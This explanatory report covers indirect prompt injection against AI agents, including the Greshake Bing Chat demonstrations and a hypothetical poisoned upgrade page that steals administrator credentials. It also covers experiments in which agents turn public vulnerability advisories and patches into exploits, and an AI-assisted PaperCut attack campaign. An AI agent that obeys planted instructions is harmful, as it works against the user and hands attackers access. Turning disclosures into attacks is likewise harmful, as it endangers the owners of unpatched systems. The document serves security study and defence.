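# Planted instructions and public vulnerability data as attack inputs for AI agents

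## How text from outside reaches an agent and causes harm

AI agents are language models that call tools (such as a command shell, browser, code editor, or network connection) in a loop to carry out a task. To do useful work, they read a lot of external content, meaning text that neither their user nor the operator of the service wrote. This includes web pages, emails, code repositories, bug reports, and advisories (notices in which software makers describe security flaws).

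External content can cause harm in two ways. Someone can plant instructions in it so that an agent working for one person starts to act for another. Or the content can be an accurate public description of a software flaw, which an attacker's agent can use to break into machines whose owners have not yet installed the fix. Both are possible because whatever an agent reads becomes part of the input the model uses to decide its next step.

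### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI, follows on the user's own machine. The user types a request. The program around the model, often called a harness, assembles a prompt that contains standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the local environment and, last, the request. Software converts this text into tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary, and the model produces new tokens in response. The output is either a final answer or a request for a tool call. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt, and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model answers without requesting another, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

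Anthropic gives an example in the documentation for its agent software. A developer asks for a fix to the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports success. The developer wrote one sentence, and nearly everything else that shaped the edit came from tool output. A comment left by a stranger in one of those files would have reached the agent the same way.

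Tool outputs accumulate alongside the user's messages throughout a session. When they fill the available space, the software replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A web page fetched at the third step can therefore still influence the thirtieth, by which time the user's original warning may be gone.

### Instructions and data in one stream

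Developers try to keep the sources apart. Each item in the Codex prompt has one of four roles, listed here from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, and assistant. Many agents also have a tool role for external data, which the model should take into account but never obey. But the markers for these roles are also tokens, in the same sequence as everything else.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of role markers. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five different markers and trained a simple classifier (a probe) to tell from the model's internal activations which marker was present. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the marker's effect on the activations. They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI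 model. With correct markers, the model's private reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% on average. The figure was 83% when they removed every marker and 85% when they labelled the entire conversation as user text. The result depended on the style of the writing, and the markers made almost no difference.

That case study covers one model and one conversation, though the researchers report similar results for others. They also report that, across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most.

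David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with older software in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In an SQL injection attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent because it doesn't separate commands from other text; it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares this to older telephone networks, where callers could operate a switch by whistling into the handset because voices and control signals shared a line. Phone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel.

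*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a proof that injection cannot be perfectly prevented as long as instructions and data share one internal representation and nothing enforces a boundary between them. If the proof holds, labelling inside a shared stream, however careful, cannot give the guarantee that a parameterised query gives. The proof leaves open how rare successful attacks could become, and it does not apply to models that enforce such a boundary. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) describes small experimental models that take in instructions and data through separate streams, and reports better resistance to injection without any special training against attacks.

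### Indirect prompt injection

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an attacker can place instructions in data that an application is likely to retrieve, and so steer the application without having access to it. They called this indirect prompt injection. Until early 2023, most work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The planted instructions might be on a public web page, in invisible text, in an email to a victim whose assistant reads the inbox, or in code that a programmer imports. A short first instruction can also direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

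Researchers tested planted instructions on Bing Chat, the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, and applications they had built themselves. In one Bing Chat session, the instructions were to persuade the user to reveal their real name without raising suspicion, with no further guidance on how. After the user asked about tomorrow's weather, the chatbot brought up plans for the day, then the user's job, and eventually gave a disguised link with a warm invitation to click. Planted text also made a mock email assistant forward that text to the contacts in the address book. In another mock application, the model saved part of the text to its long-term memory. After a reset, it followed the planted instructions again as soon as the user asked about the previous conversation. Bing Chat also followed instructions hidden in a page, although its filters would have stopped the same instructions if a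 user had typed them.

These demonstrations did not report success rates. The home-made applications processed prepared content, and the researchers tested Bing's page-reading feature on their own local pages. The models are also long out of date. The structure of the attack has lasted, however, and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, still describes it as a problem one does not solve and move on from.

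### How a software flaw becomes public knowledge

The other kind of harm starts with vulnerability information that people publish for good reasons, at the end of a fairly settled procedure. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the steps. It comes from CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated such disclosures since 1988.

A researcher discovers a vulnerability and reports it privately to the vendor, or to a coordinator if necessary. The recipient checks the report and decides how urgent it is. The vendor then develops and tests a patch. Meanwhile, the parties normally keep the flaw secret, which is called an embargo. In its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA aims for the finder, the vendor and the agency to disclose simultaneously, so that users learn about the problem and what they can do about it at the same time.

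At that moment the vendor releases the patch and an advisory that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. The flaw also has a CVE record, which gives it a unique number and a short description in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Someone may publish a proof of concept, code that shows the flaw can be exploited. The last step is slow because everyone who runs the software has to install the update themselves.

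Before a fix exists, the flaw is a zero-day vulnerability, because the vendor has had no days, or too few, to deal with it. Afterwards it is an n-day vulnerability (some papers write "one-day"), which has been disclosed or patched but is still open on every system that has not updated. The flaw on an unpatched machine stays the same when a zero-day becomes an n-day, but more people know about it. CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* acknowledges that knowledge of vulnerabilities can increase an adversary's advantage when the people running the software have no way to remedy them.

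AI is already putting pressure on both the reporting and updating stages of this procedure. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a legal briefing, describes Gold Eagle, a US clearing house set up to take in, validate and deduplicate AI-enabled vulnerability reports at scale. Digital Today's *US government cuts deadline to 3 days for top AI-era cyber flaws* relays a report that new CISA guidance gives federal agencies as little as three days to patch or disable software with the most dangerous flaws.

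### Two routes to harm

In the first route, then, text commands a victim's agent. In the second, text informs an attacker's agent.

The two routes differ first in who runs the agent. A hijacked agent belongs to the victim and works with the victim's files, passwords and permissions, while the attacker supplies only text. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy", after the older security problem in which an unprivileged outsider gets a privileged program to act on their behalf. On the second route, the attacker owns the agent, and the victim may not use AI at all.

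Only the first route, planted instructions, requires an attacker to alter a page or write something new, such as a bug report, and get the agent to read it. The second route, public vulnerability data, can use a vendor's accurate advisory as published, and the more helpful the advisory is, the more useful it is for an attack.

Different people can therefore intervene in each kind of attack. A hijacking can fail because the page's host removed the planted text, because the model did not follow it, or because the developer never gave the agent a tool that could do the damage. The operator of an attacker's agent wants the damage done, so others have to intervene. The company that serves the model can refuse requests or close the account, unless the attacker runs a downloadable model on their own hardware. Whoever discloses the flaw can choose how much detail to publish and when. The owner of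 the vulnerable system can install the patch, which fixes that flaw but does not protect against planted instructions.

A hypothetical case shows how similar the two routes are. A company that sells a document-conversion server discloses in a published advisory that versions before 4.2 mishandle certain uploads, which lets an outsider run programs on the server. Version 4.2 fixes this, and the advisory links to upgrade instructions.

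An administrator asks a hospital's patching agent to deal with the week's advisories. The agent fetches this one, compares the version numbers with the hospital's inventory and finds two affected servers. It then opens the linked page, follows the steps and confirms that both servers now run 4.2.

An attacker's agent fetches the same advisory. The version range shows which servers to look for. The description of the flaw narrows down where in the code to search, and comparing the old and new versions (a patch diff) narrows it further. Researchers have tested whether an agent can get from there to a working attack. If it can, the hospital's safety depends on whether its own agent finishes before the attacker's.

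Now suppose that someone gains the ability to edit the linked page and adds a step before the upgrade, worded like the rest, that hands over the server's administrator credentials. The advisory itself is unchanged and still accurate. The hospital's agent follows the link as usual, reads the page into its context, and carries out the extra step with the permissions the hospital gave it. The upgrade may then succeed, in which case both servers would be patched, but the attacker would have administrator access to them without having exploited the flaw.

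The rule that an agent should treat tool output as information, never as commands, helps little here because the administrator asked the agent to follow instructions on a page that neither of them wrote. The genuine steps and the added one come from the same address, in the same format and with the same apparent purpose. A safeguard that limits what the agent can do, whatever the page contains, is more likely to work than one that relies on the model to spot the added step.

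### Why "supply chain" fits

A software supply chain is the set of components that a product takes in from other people, and a supply-chain attack alters one component to reach everyone downstream. Text now spreads in the same way. In the invented case, the attacker edits the page once, and it reaches every customer's patching agent that follows the link. Greshake and colleagues outlined a similar attack in 2023, in which an attacker changes the public documentation of a popular code repository. Developers download the altered documentation, which then enters the context of their coding models and contaminates the suggestions.

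Altered text is also harder to catch than altered code. The researchers put their instructions in a comment, which no automated test executes, and concluded that only manual review would find them. The injection could work on Copilot, but it was very sensitive to context and much less effective inside larger applications. Present-day agents are more exposed than a tool that completes a line of code, because they deliberately open documentation and then act on it.

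### Planted instructions on the open web

For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google researchers gauged how often people plant instructions on public web pages by searching Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots hold two to three billion pages each, for familiar injection phrases. They used the company's Gemini model to assess the intent of each hit and whether it looked out of place, then reviewed the results by hand. Most of the raw hits were harmless articles about prompt injection. The rest included pranks, guidance for AI summarisers, attempts to gain better placement in AI recommendations, attempts to drive crawlers away, and malicious instructions intended to steal data or delete files. The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

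Google published no absolute counts with the 32% figure, so the growth could amount to a few dozen pages or many thousands. The search would miss unusual wording, and the archive leaves out most social media. Google also found that the attempts were mostly unsophisticated. Much of the malicious material looked like individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks, and the more advanced techniques that researchers had published were largely absent. Google nonetheless expects attempts to grow in both number and quality. The 32% increase is a sign of rising interest, but it doesn't show how many agents followed the instructions. A similar scan isn't possible for the second route because attackers plant nothing, and an advisory looks the same whether or not an attacker's agent has read it.

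## Experiments that gave agents vulnerability descriptions

Most of the evidence on how well agents can use public vulnerability data in attacks comes from laboratory experiments. Researchers set up a copy of vulnerable software, give an agent some of the public information about the flaw, and count how often the agent breaks in. Later studies still build on an April 2024 experiment, although the model it tested is long out of date.

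### Fifteen flaws and GPT-4

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 flaws in open-source software for *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. Fourteen had CVE records, and the other, ACIDRain, came from an academic paper on web shops whose databases mishandle simultaneous requests. They excluded closed-source software and any flaw they could not reproduce, and ran everything in a sandbox.

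The agent consisted of a language model and 91 lines of code. Its 1,056-token prompt encouraged it to be creative, keep going and try different approaches. It had a web browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a code interpreter, and it could retrieve the CVE description.

The researchers ran the agent five times on each flaw and checked by hand whether each attack had worked. With GPT-4 as the model, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws at least once, which is the 87% reported in the paper's abstract. The success rate per attempt was 40%. With GPT-3.5 or any of eight open-source models, the agent exploited none of the flaws.

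ZAP and Metasploit, two open-source tools that penetration testers use to look for weaknesses, also scored zero. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers could not run the tools on several of the flaws, such as those in Python packages, and they acknowledge that neither tool exploits flaws autonomously.

GPT-4 failed on two flaws, one in Iris, a web platform for incident responders, and one in a program called Hertzbeat. Iris relies on JavaScript for navigation, and the agent kept trying to use forms and buttons before it had made them available. The detailed description of the Hertzbeat flaw was in Chinese, which may have confused the agent because its prompt was in English.

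An attempt cost $3.52 on average, or $8.80 per success at the 40% rate. Fang and colleagues compared this with $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour of work at $50 an hour.

### What removing the description changed

The researchers then removed the CVE description but kept the model, tools and targets the same. GPT-4 now exploited only one flaw out of 15, or 7%. The drop measures how much the description helped this particular agent. Without it, the agent had to work out what was wrong with the software before it could build an attack.

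Fang and colleagues conclude that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it, but their results do not fully support this. Without the description, GPT-4 identified the correct flaw in five of 15 cases (33.3%) but exploited only one of those five. Based on its success rate with the description, it should have exploited about four of them if finding the flaw had been the only obstacle.

So the description probably supplied more than the name of the flaw, perhaps the affected component or the entry point. The limit on how much text the model could hold may also have constrained the agent. It averaged 24.3 actions with the description and 21.3 without, and the researchers suspect that this limit kept the numbers close together. They also noticed that, without the description, the agent would list several kinds of attack, then try variants of only one without returning to the others.

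GPT-4 reportedly found 55.6% of the flaws published after its training data ended, but there were 11 of those flaws, and no whole number out of 11 gives 55.6%. Five out of nine does, and the agent exploited nine of these flaws when given the description, so the researchers may have divided by nine instead of 11.

### Rohlf's objections

Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, objected that the set was small and consisted mostly of simple web flaws, and that public exploits were available to the agent.

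The test set had only 15 vulnerabilities, so each one is worth 6.7 percentage points. The 82% that the paper reports for flaws newer than GPT-4's training data is nine out of 11. The 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 62% to 96% for 13 successes in 15, and from about 1% to 30% for one in 15. Both success rates are therefore imprecise, but the intervals don't overlap, so the small sample is unlikely to explain the gap between them. This calculation treats the 15 as a random sample of vulnerabilities, which they weren't, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of all CVEs an agent like this could exploit.

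Rohlf is mostly right about web flaws. Eight of the 15 belong to three familiar classes:

- five are cross-site scripting, where a site ends up running an attacker's script in other visitors' browsers;
- two are cross-site request forgery, where a logged-in user's browser sends a request that the user never intended;
- one is SQL injection.

Most of the others are also in web software. The clear exceptions are an escape from a software container (an isolated environment for running a program) and a flaw in a Python astronomy package.

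It is harder to judge whether the flaws were simple. The ACIDRain attack required the agent to place a test order, record the fields the shop expected, and write a program that exploited a race between requests. But a long attack wasn't necessarily difficult. In one successful attack on a WordPress plug-in, the agent took 100 steps and used 70 of them to navigate the site.

The experiment's design does not rule out that the agent used public exploits. The agent had web search, and the paper doesn't describe blocking pages that contain exploits or checking whether the agent had used one. Fang and colleagues point out that many disclosures lack step-by-step instructions, but others may include them. The training cutoff doesn't rule out this possibility either, because web search can return pages published after it.

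Online search also makes the comparison without the description harder to interpret. An agent has to know which flaw it is after to search for a ready-made exploit, so part of the fall from 13 to one could come from losing a good search query. The container escape took 10.6 actions on average, the fewest of any flaw in the set. The agent could have adapted something it found online, or the flaw could simply have a short exploit.

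This is a serious gap in the evidence about GPT-4's own skill. It matters less to the owner of an unpatched server, because a real attacker's agent can also search the web.

### CVE-Bench: 40 flaws, with and without the description

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes several of the same researchers, repeated the comparison on a larger set of 40 flaws in open-source web applications. All had severity scores of at least 9 out of 10 and were published between 1 May and 14 June 2024.

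In the zero-day setting, the agent received the application's address, a list of eight attack goals, and rules about what it must leave alone. In the one-day setting, it also received the vulnerability's short description from the US National Vulnerability Database. For one WordPress plug-in, the description gave the affected versions, the missing permission check, and the consequence in two sentences. It didn't identify the vulnerable page, which the researchers found using the patch.

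An attack counted as successful if it achieved any of the eight goals, such as reading a secret database table, logging in as the administrator or making the site unresponsive. An automatic grader alongside the application checked for each goal. The researchers took 5 to 24 hours per flaw to set up the software and reproduce an exploit. The half hour in the earlier cost comparison therefore looks low, even if setup took much of the researchers' time.

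Three agent programs, all running GPT-4o, got 30 steps per task and five attempts. The paper's results section reports a best score of 13% without the description and 25% with it, or about five and ten of the 40 flaws. Its introduction, however, gives 13% as the best score with the description. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on self-modifying security agents that collects published CVE-Bench results, lists the original scores as 10% without the description and 12.5% with it, or four and five flaws. Depending on which figures are right, the description raised the best score by about five flaws or by one.

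One of the three programs, AutoGPT, did better over five attempts without the description. The grader counted any attack that reached the goal, even through an unintended flaw. In a payroll application, the CVE described an injection flaw in one page, but AutoGPT got in through an easier injection flaw in the login form. A description can therefore direct an agent to a harder flaw than the one it would have found on its own.

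Most attempts failed in both settings. The agents tried too few kinds of attack, got distracted by scanning ports or studying the grading server, and reasoned poorly about complicated flaws. They also misused their tools. In one run that eventually succeeded, a team of agents confirmed an injection flaw with sqlmap, a program that automates injection attacks, then wasted 12 attempts on handwritten attacks before returning to sqlmap.

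Some of the successes recorded on CVE-Bench weren't real. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) audited the graders and found that one looked for a delay command in the database log without checking that the database had executed it, which overstated performance by 32.5%. Another goal was to make the website contact a forbidden server, but agents could get credit by contacting the server themselves. Closing that loophole lowered success rates by 10%. Later versions of the benchmark include fixes for both.

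### From CVE records to exploits in bulk

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) gave agents nearly all the public information about each vulnerability, while CVE-Bench gave them a sentence or two. The paper's system, CVE-GENIE, starts from a CVE number and downloads the source code of the last vulnerable version, the description, the weakness type, the patch, and any linked advisories and proofs of concept. One group of agents condenses this material, another rebuilds the vulnerable software, another writes an exploit, and the last writes a program to check that the exploit works. Critic agents review the work along the way.

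The researchers built it to produce test data for security research, since doing this by hand is slow. They cite an earlier project in which 43 people spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux memory flaws.

CVE-GENIE produced a working exploit and a program that verified it for 428 of 841 CVEs (51%) published between June 2024 and May 2025, across 22 programming languages. The average cost was $2.77 per CVE. If that average covers failures as well, each success cost about $5.44.

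The 51% figure covers very different tasks. In the paper's main worked example, a denial-of-service flaw in a Python library, the advisory contained a proof of concept, and the agents had to get it running. Where no advisory or proof of concept was available, the agents had to work from the patch or the source code.

Rebuilding the software caused much of the difficulty. In early trials, setup failed because agents missed errors in the projects' instructions, such as wrong file paths. Large projects also contained more text than a single agent could handle. Ullah and colleagues therefore split the work into stages. They report that OpenAI's o3 model on its own could not complete the whole process for a single CVE.

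*One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes another share of the failures to using the same sequence of steps for every CVE. Many web flaws only appear once the application is in a particular state. To show that one user can read another user's files, for example, an agent needs two accounts and a file that belongs to one of them. If it has to set this up while also working on the attack, it must split its attention and budget between the two. With flaws in libraries or command-line programs, the hard part is usually getting the right version to build, and the attack tends to be more direct.

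The TAILOR system takes the same kinds of public material as CVE-GENIE but handles web flaws in a separate process. One stage prepares the accounts and data, then another attempts the exploit. A verification step compares the observed effect with a specification of what counts as evidence of a successful exploit.

On 200 CVEs that the team chose for their complexity, TAILOR reproduced 59.24% of the web flaws and 44.19% of the others. Those percentages are consistent with 93 of 157 and 19 of 43, or 112 of the 200. This result can't be compared directly with CVE-GENIE's 51%, because TAILOR's cases were different and deliberately harder.

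Neither rate directly measures the risk of a real attack. An agent's failure to rebuild a target in the laboratory doesn't protect real systems, which are already running. But agents that build their own target can read its source code and create any accounts they need, which an outside attacker may not be able to do.

### ExploitGym: from a crash to control

Web applications are relatively easy targets. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) instead covers programs where the usual flaw is a mistake in handling memory. Such a mistake may only crash the program, and turning the crash into control over the machine takes skill. The benchmark has 898 cases: 520 in ordinary programs and libraries, 185 in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome) and 193 in the Linux kernel.

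The agent gets the source code, the compiled program and its configuration, a description of the flaw, and an input that triggers it. The researchers withhold the patch by default. To succeed, the agent has to run code with privileges it should not have and use them to retrieve a secret string, the flag. A second agent reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the first agent used the described flaw. CVE-Bench lacked this check and counted an attack as successful however the agent got in.

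In the main experiment, each agent had one two-hour attempt per case. The standard defences against memory attacks were off, as were the safety filters that the AI companies normally apply.

| Model | Retrieved the flag | Used the intended flaw | Share of 898 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 1.7% |
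| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0.4% |

Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, received slightly different instructions from the other models. Only one judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored its runs, whereas two judges scored the runs that Anthropic did not carry out. In a check against human experts, Claude Opus 4.6 judged 56 of 58 cases correctly. In the other two, it wrongly credited an exploit for an unrelated flaw, so Mythos Preview's count of 157 may be slightly too high.

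The material supplied to an agent can be far from a working attack. In one of GPT-5.4's successes, the input crashed only a debugging build of V8 and produced a harmless error message on the normal build. The agent worked out which property of the input caused the problem, built a variant that read memory it should not have reached, and extended this step by step until it could run code. The same model could not do this with the usual defences on.

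The agents failed for several reasons. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of cases and Mythos Preview on 24%. When given six hours, Mythos Preview was still solving more cases well after the second hour. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23, even without the filters. Some cases may have no solution, since a flaw that crashes a program does not always allow anything worse, and Wang and colleagues did not have a working exploit for every case.

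The researchers then repeated the solved cases with standard defences on, including one that randomises where a program's code and data sit in memory. Mythos Preview still solved 45 of its 157 cases, and GPT-5.5 still solved 21 of its 120. With OpenAI's default safety filters on, GPT-5.5 exploited nothing, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped the agent before it made any tool calls.

Newer models have higher reported scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* gives OpenAI's own ExploitGym result for GPT-5.5 as 25.95%, almost double the 13.4% above. OpenAI may have counted differently, since its figure is close to the 23.4% of cases in which GPT-5.5 retrieved the flag by any route. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary account of that model's release in September 2026, lists 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.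 If those figures are right, OpenAI's strongest released model still fails on more than half the cases when it has the description, the source code and a crashing input.

### Whether the description still matters

These success rates cannot be compared by date to establish a trend, because the experiments' assessment protocols are not comparable. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers and found that this is often the case. Isolating what a description adds requires running the same agent on the same flaws with and without it. In 2024, GPT-4 succeeded on 13 flaws with descriptions and one without. The 2025 CVE-Bench result was ten with descriptions and five without, or five with and four without.

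No equivalent comparison from 2026 has turned up so far. ExploitGym was designed to allow one, since testers can withhold the description, the crashing input and the patch independently, but its main results don't include it.

The closest evidence covers only the half of such an experiment in which the agent gets no description. *CyberEvolver* cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a February 2026 model that scored 90% on 34 of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks without the description or the source code. A year earlier, the best score without a description was at most 13%. On those 34 tasks, a description could have added at most ten percentage points to the model's score.

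The 90% figure may be too high, because OpenAI used the first version of the benchmark, which predates the grader fixes. *CyberEvolver* also reports a fault in the WordPress tasks, where the grader could count the software's own start-up changes as a successful attack. Two other agent systems from early 2026 scored 20.5% and 25% on single attempts, each under its own settings. Still, grading errors would have to be very large to explain the whole rise from 13%.

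Other results suggest that strong models depend less on being told where to look. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 retrieved 90 of its 210 flags through a flaw other than the one described, and Mythos Preview retrieved 69 of its 226 that way. Often the agent noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the one it was given. Occasionally it judged the given flaw hopeless and looked for a new one. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found and exploited zero-day flaws in several real systems. Irregular's later *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as consistently able to find and exploit serious flaws, though not in fully hardened targets.

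Public vulnerability data narrows the search for a flaw, so it helps more when searching is a larger part of the work. The advantage has probably shrunk a good deal since 2024 for small web applications that a current model can search thoroughly by itself. Knowing where the flaw is should still help with a browser engine or a kernel, where there is far more code to search. But the agents that failed in ExploitGym already had that information. The remaining difficulty there is mostly in building the exploit, which a description alone doesn't solve. A patch or a proof of concept may help more, which is why the debate over withholding details covers those as well.

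The description may also save time, which matters when an attacker is trying to act before an administrator installs a patch. In CVE-Bench, AutoGPT took an average of 264 seconds per task with the description and 3,642 without it. A second program took 602 seconds with it and 876 without, and the third was slightly slower with it. These figures measure how long runs took to finish, and most runs finished without a successful attack.

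The agent had a good deal of help even in the runs without a description. In CVE-Bench, it knew which application to attack and which eight outcomes to aim for, and it could assume that the application had a serious flaw. An advisory identifies a vulnerable product for a real attacker, who would otherwise have to choose a product to examine and might find nothing in it. None of these experiments measured that advantage, because each one gave the agent its target.

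## The PaperCut attacks and Google's exploit_agent finding

At the end of August 2026, an attacker broke into hundreds of print servers, using agents to find targets and build an exploit.

The servers ran PaperCut NG or PaperCut MF, which organisations use to manage printing, copying and scanning. According to GreyNoise, a security firm that records attacks through a worldwide network of sensors, such servers are valuable because PaperCut on Windows runs by default with the highest privileges on the machine, and the machine usually belongs to the organisation's domain. The domain is the central system that manages the organisation's accounts and computers, and anyone with domain administrator rights controls all of them.

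### From an empty workspace to a break-in

PaperCut published its advisory on 27 August. GreyNoise's timeline of the attack starts at 14:44 UTC on 31 August, when the attacker, probably a Russian speaker, created a workspace. The attacker's agents downloaded the advisory and the unpatched and patched versions of the software, then searched the web for proofs of concept.

By 15:18 they had a first list of servers that might be vulnerable. By 15:54 they had compared the two versions, developed exploits and tried them on patched and unpatched servers in Africa, apparently without gaining access. At 16:04 the agent software prompted the attacker for permission to continue. Five minutes later they had a program that could check many servers in parallel, and it soon identified 462 candidates.

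The agents also built a small test network with a vulnerable PaperCut server, a domain server and eight invented users, where they practised running code and collecting credentials. The first break-in at a real organisation, in Australia, came at 18:39, just under four hours after the attacker created the workspace. Gaining domain administrator rights there took another two hours and 20 minutes.

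Almost every step used material that anyone can obtain:

| Step | Public material |
|---|---|
| Learning about the flaws | PaperCut's advisory and a search for proofs of concept |
| Locating the flaws in the code | The vulnerable and patched versions of the software |
| Finding servers to attack | Results from Netlas.io, a service that scans the internet |
| Sorting servers by country | A free database that matches network addresses to countries |
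| Practising the attack | A copy of the vulnerable version |
| Taking over the wider network | Published security-testing tools and, at some victims, unpatched flaws from 2021 |

The workspace was empty, but the attacker was experienced. GreyNoise had tracked the same server since early July for attacks on products from five other companies, and the attacker reused a list of countries from earlier campaigns. A beginner might have needed much longer than four hours, even with the same model and public material.

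### Eleven organisations in 26 seconds

The main campaign started at 08:30 UTC on 1 September. It reached 11 organisations in the first 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September, when GreyNoise recorded the last break-in, the attacker had compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Schools and other educational bodies accounted for 204 of the installations. GreyNoise attributes this mainly to PaperCut's customer base.

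The 26 seconds probably reflect ordinary automation more than language models. Blackpoint Cyber, a second security firm, recovered the attacker's code and described it in *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*. The program followed fixed rules and could process up to 200 targets at once. Once an exploit works, a conventional program can repeat it across a prepared list that quickly. GreyNoise refers to hundreds of AI agents, but Blackpoint's description suggests that much of the parallel work didn't need a model. The four hours of preparation are better evidence of what the agents contributed.

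The attacker got much less out of most victims than the total of 440 installations suggests. GreyNoise counts 280 installations where the attacker stole credentials, 147 where the attacker took secrets from the operating system or domain, and only 12 organisations where the attacker gained domain administrator rights. The figure of 12 may be slightly wrong, because the timeline places the first such takeover in Australia, but GreyNoise's table by country shows none there.

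The successful domain takeovers took between five and 144 minutes, and one at an American high school took seven. The attacker didn't immediately follow up on every break-in, so some of the organisations that kept control of their domains may have been just as vulnerable.

At least one organisation kept the attacker out with Cloudflare's web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach the server. GreyNoise takes this as evidence that conventional defences still work against attackers with AI, although one blocked attempt doesn't show how often they work.

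The attacker also tried to keep the campaign out of 28 countries, including Russia and China, but did not fully succeed. According to GreyNoise's table, 20 of the 440 compromised installations were in eight of those countries, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil. GreyNoise presents this as agents deviating from what the attacker wanted, but says the reason is uncertain.

A model may have disregarded an instruction, but Blackpoint found that a script applied the exclusions using the geolocation data, so a programming error or a wrong database entry could have had the same result. The list also changed during the campaign. A later instruction to the agents excluded Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe from new target lists, and those four countries account for 16 of the 20 installations. The attacker may have noticed the mistake and tried to correct it.

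### What the advisory added

Other attackers were already exploiting the flaws when PaperCut published its advisory, so they did not need it. The Dutch cybersecurity agency, NCSC (2026), also notes that exploitation began before updates were available.

They would not have learned much from the first version anyway. According to Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026), it gave no CVE number, vulnerability type or technical details. It revealed only that someone was exploiting a flaw in PaperCut servers.

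More information followed within days. The update log in PaperCut's *URGENT Security Advisory* (2026) shows a first emergency patch at 02:10 on 28 August, Australian Eastern time (the afternoon of 27 August in UTC). PaperCut assigned CVE numbers on the 28th. On the 30th it added log entries and file names that administrators could look for, which gave some clues about how the attack worked. Rapid7 reports that by the 31st, Metasploit had a public module for the exploit and CISA had listed both flaws as exploited.

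Neither GreyNoise nor Blackpoint found signs that this attacker could exploit the flaws before publication. Their earliest evidence of the project shows agents collecting public material. Publication therefore probably enabled this attacker to exploit flaws that a few others could already use. The patch probably helped more than the wording of the advisory, because it let the agents compare the code before and after the fix.

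It is uncertain how much the patch helped, because the agents also searched for ready-made exploits, and one was available by the end of that day. Web search complicated the GPT-4 experiment in the same way. Blackpoint's files show that the project documented the code changes and reproduced the attack in its own lab, which suggests that comparing the code did help. Later, when the attacker's own exploit proved unreliable, the project also used the Metasploit module.

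Owners learned from the same publication that they needed to protect themselves, and they had about four days and two and a half hours to do so between the first emergency patch and this attacker's first break-in. By 10 September, PaperCut reported that most customers had patched their servers or put them behind a firewall.

But installing patches quickly may not have been enough. Rapid7 says attackers could bypass the first emergency patch, and organisations on the first or second were not fully protected. PaperCut released the third at 08:22 UTC on 1 September, eight minutes before the main campaign started. An administrator who had installed each patch within hours could still have been on the second. GreyNoise's summary doesn't give the number of victims who had installed an earlier patch. PaperCut also recommended blocking access from outside addresses, which would have kept this attacker's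 requests away from the server even if the patch was incomplete.

### The person behind the agents

Blackpoint found the campaign while investigating an attack on an internet-facing PaperCut server. The investigation led to the attacker's server that GreyNoise also identified, which had a publicly accessible web directory. The directory contained code, target lists and progress notes written in the voice of an assistant working for a user.

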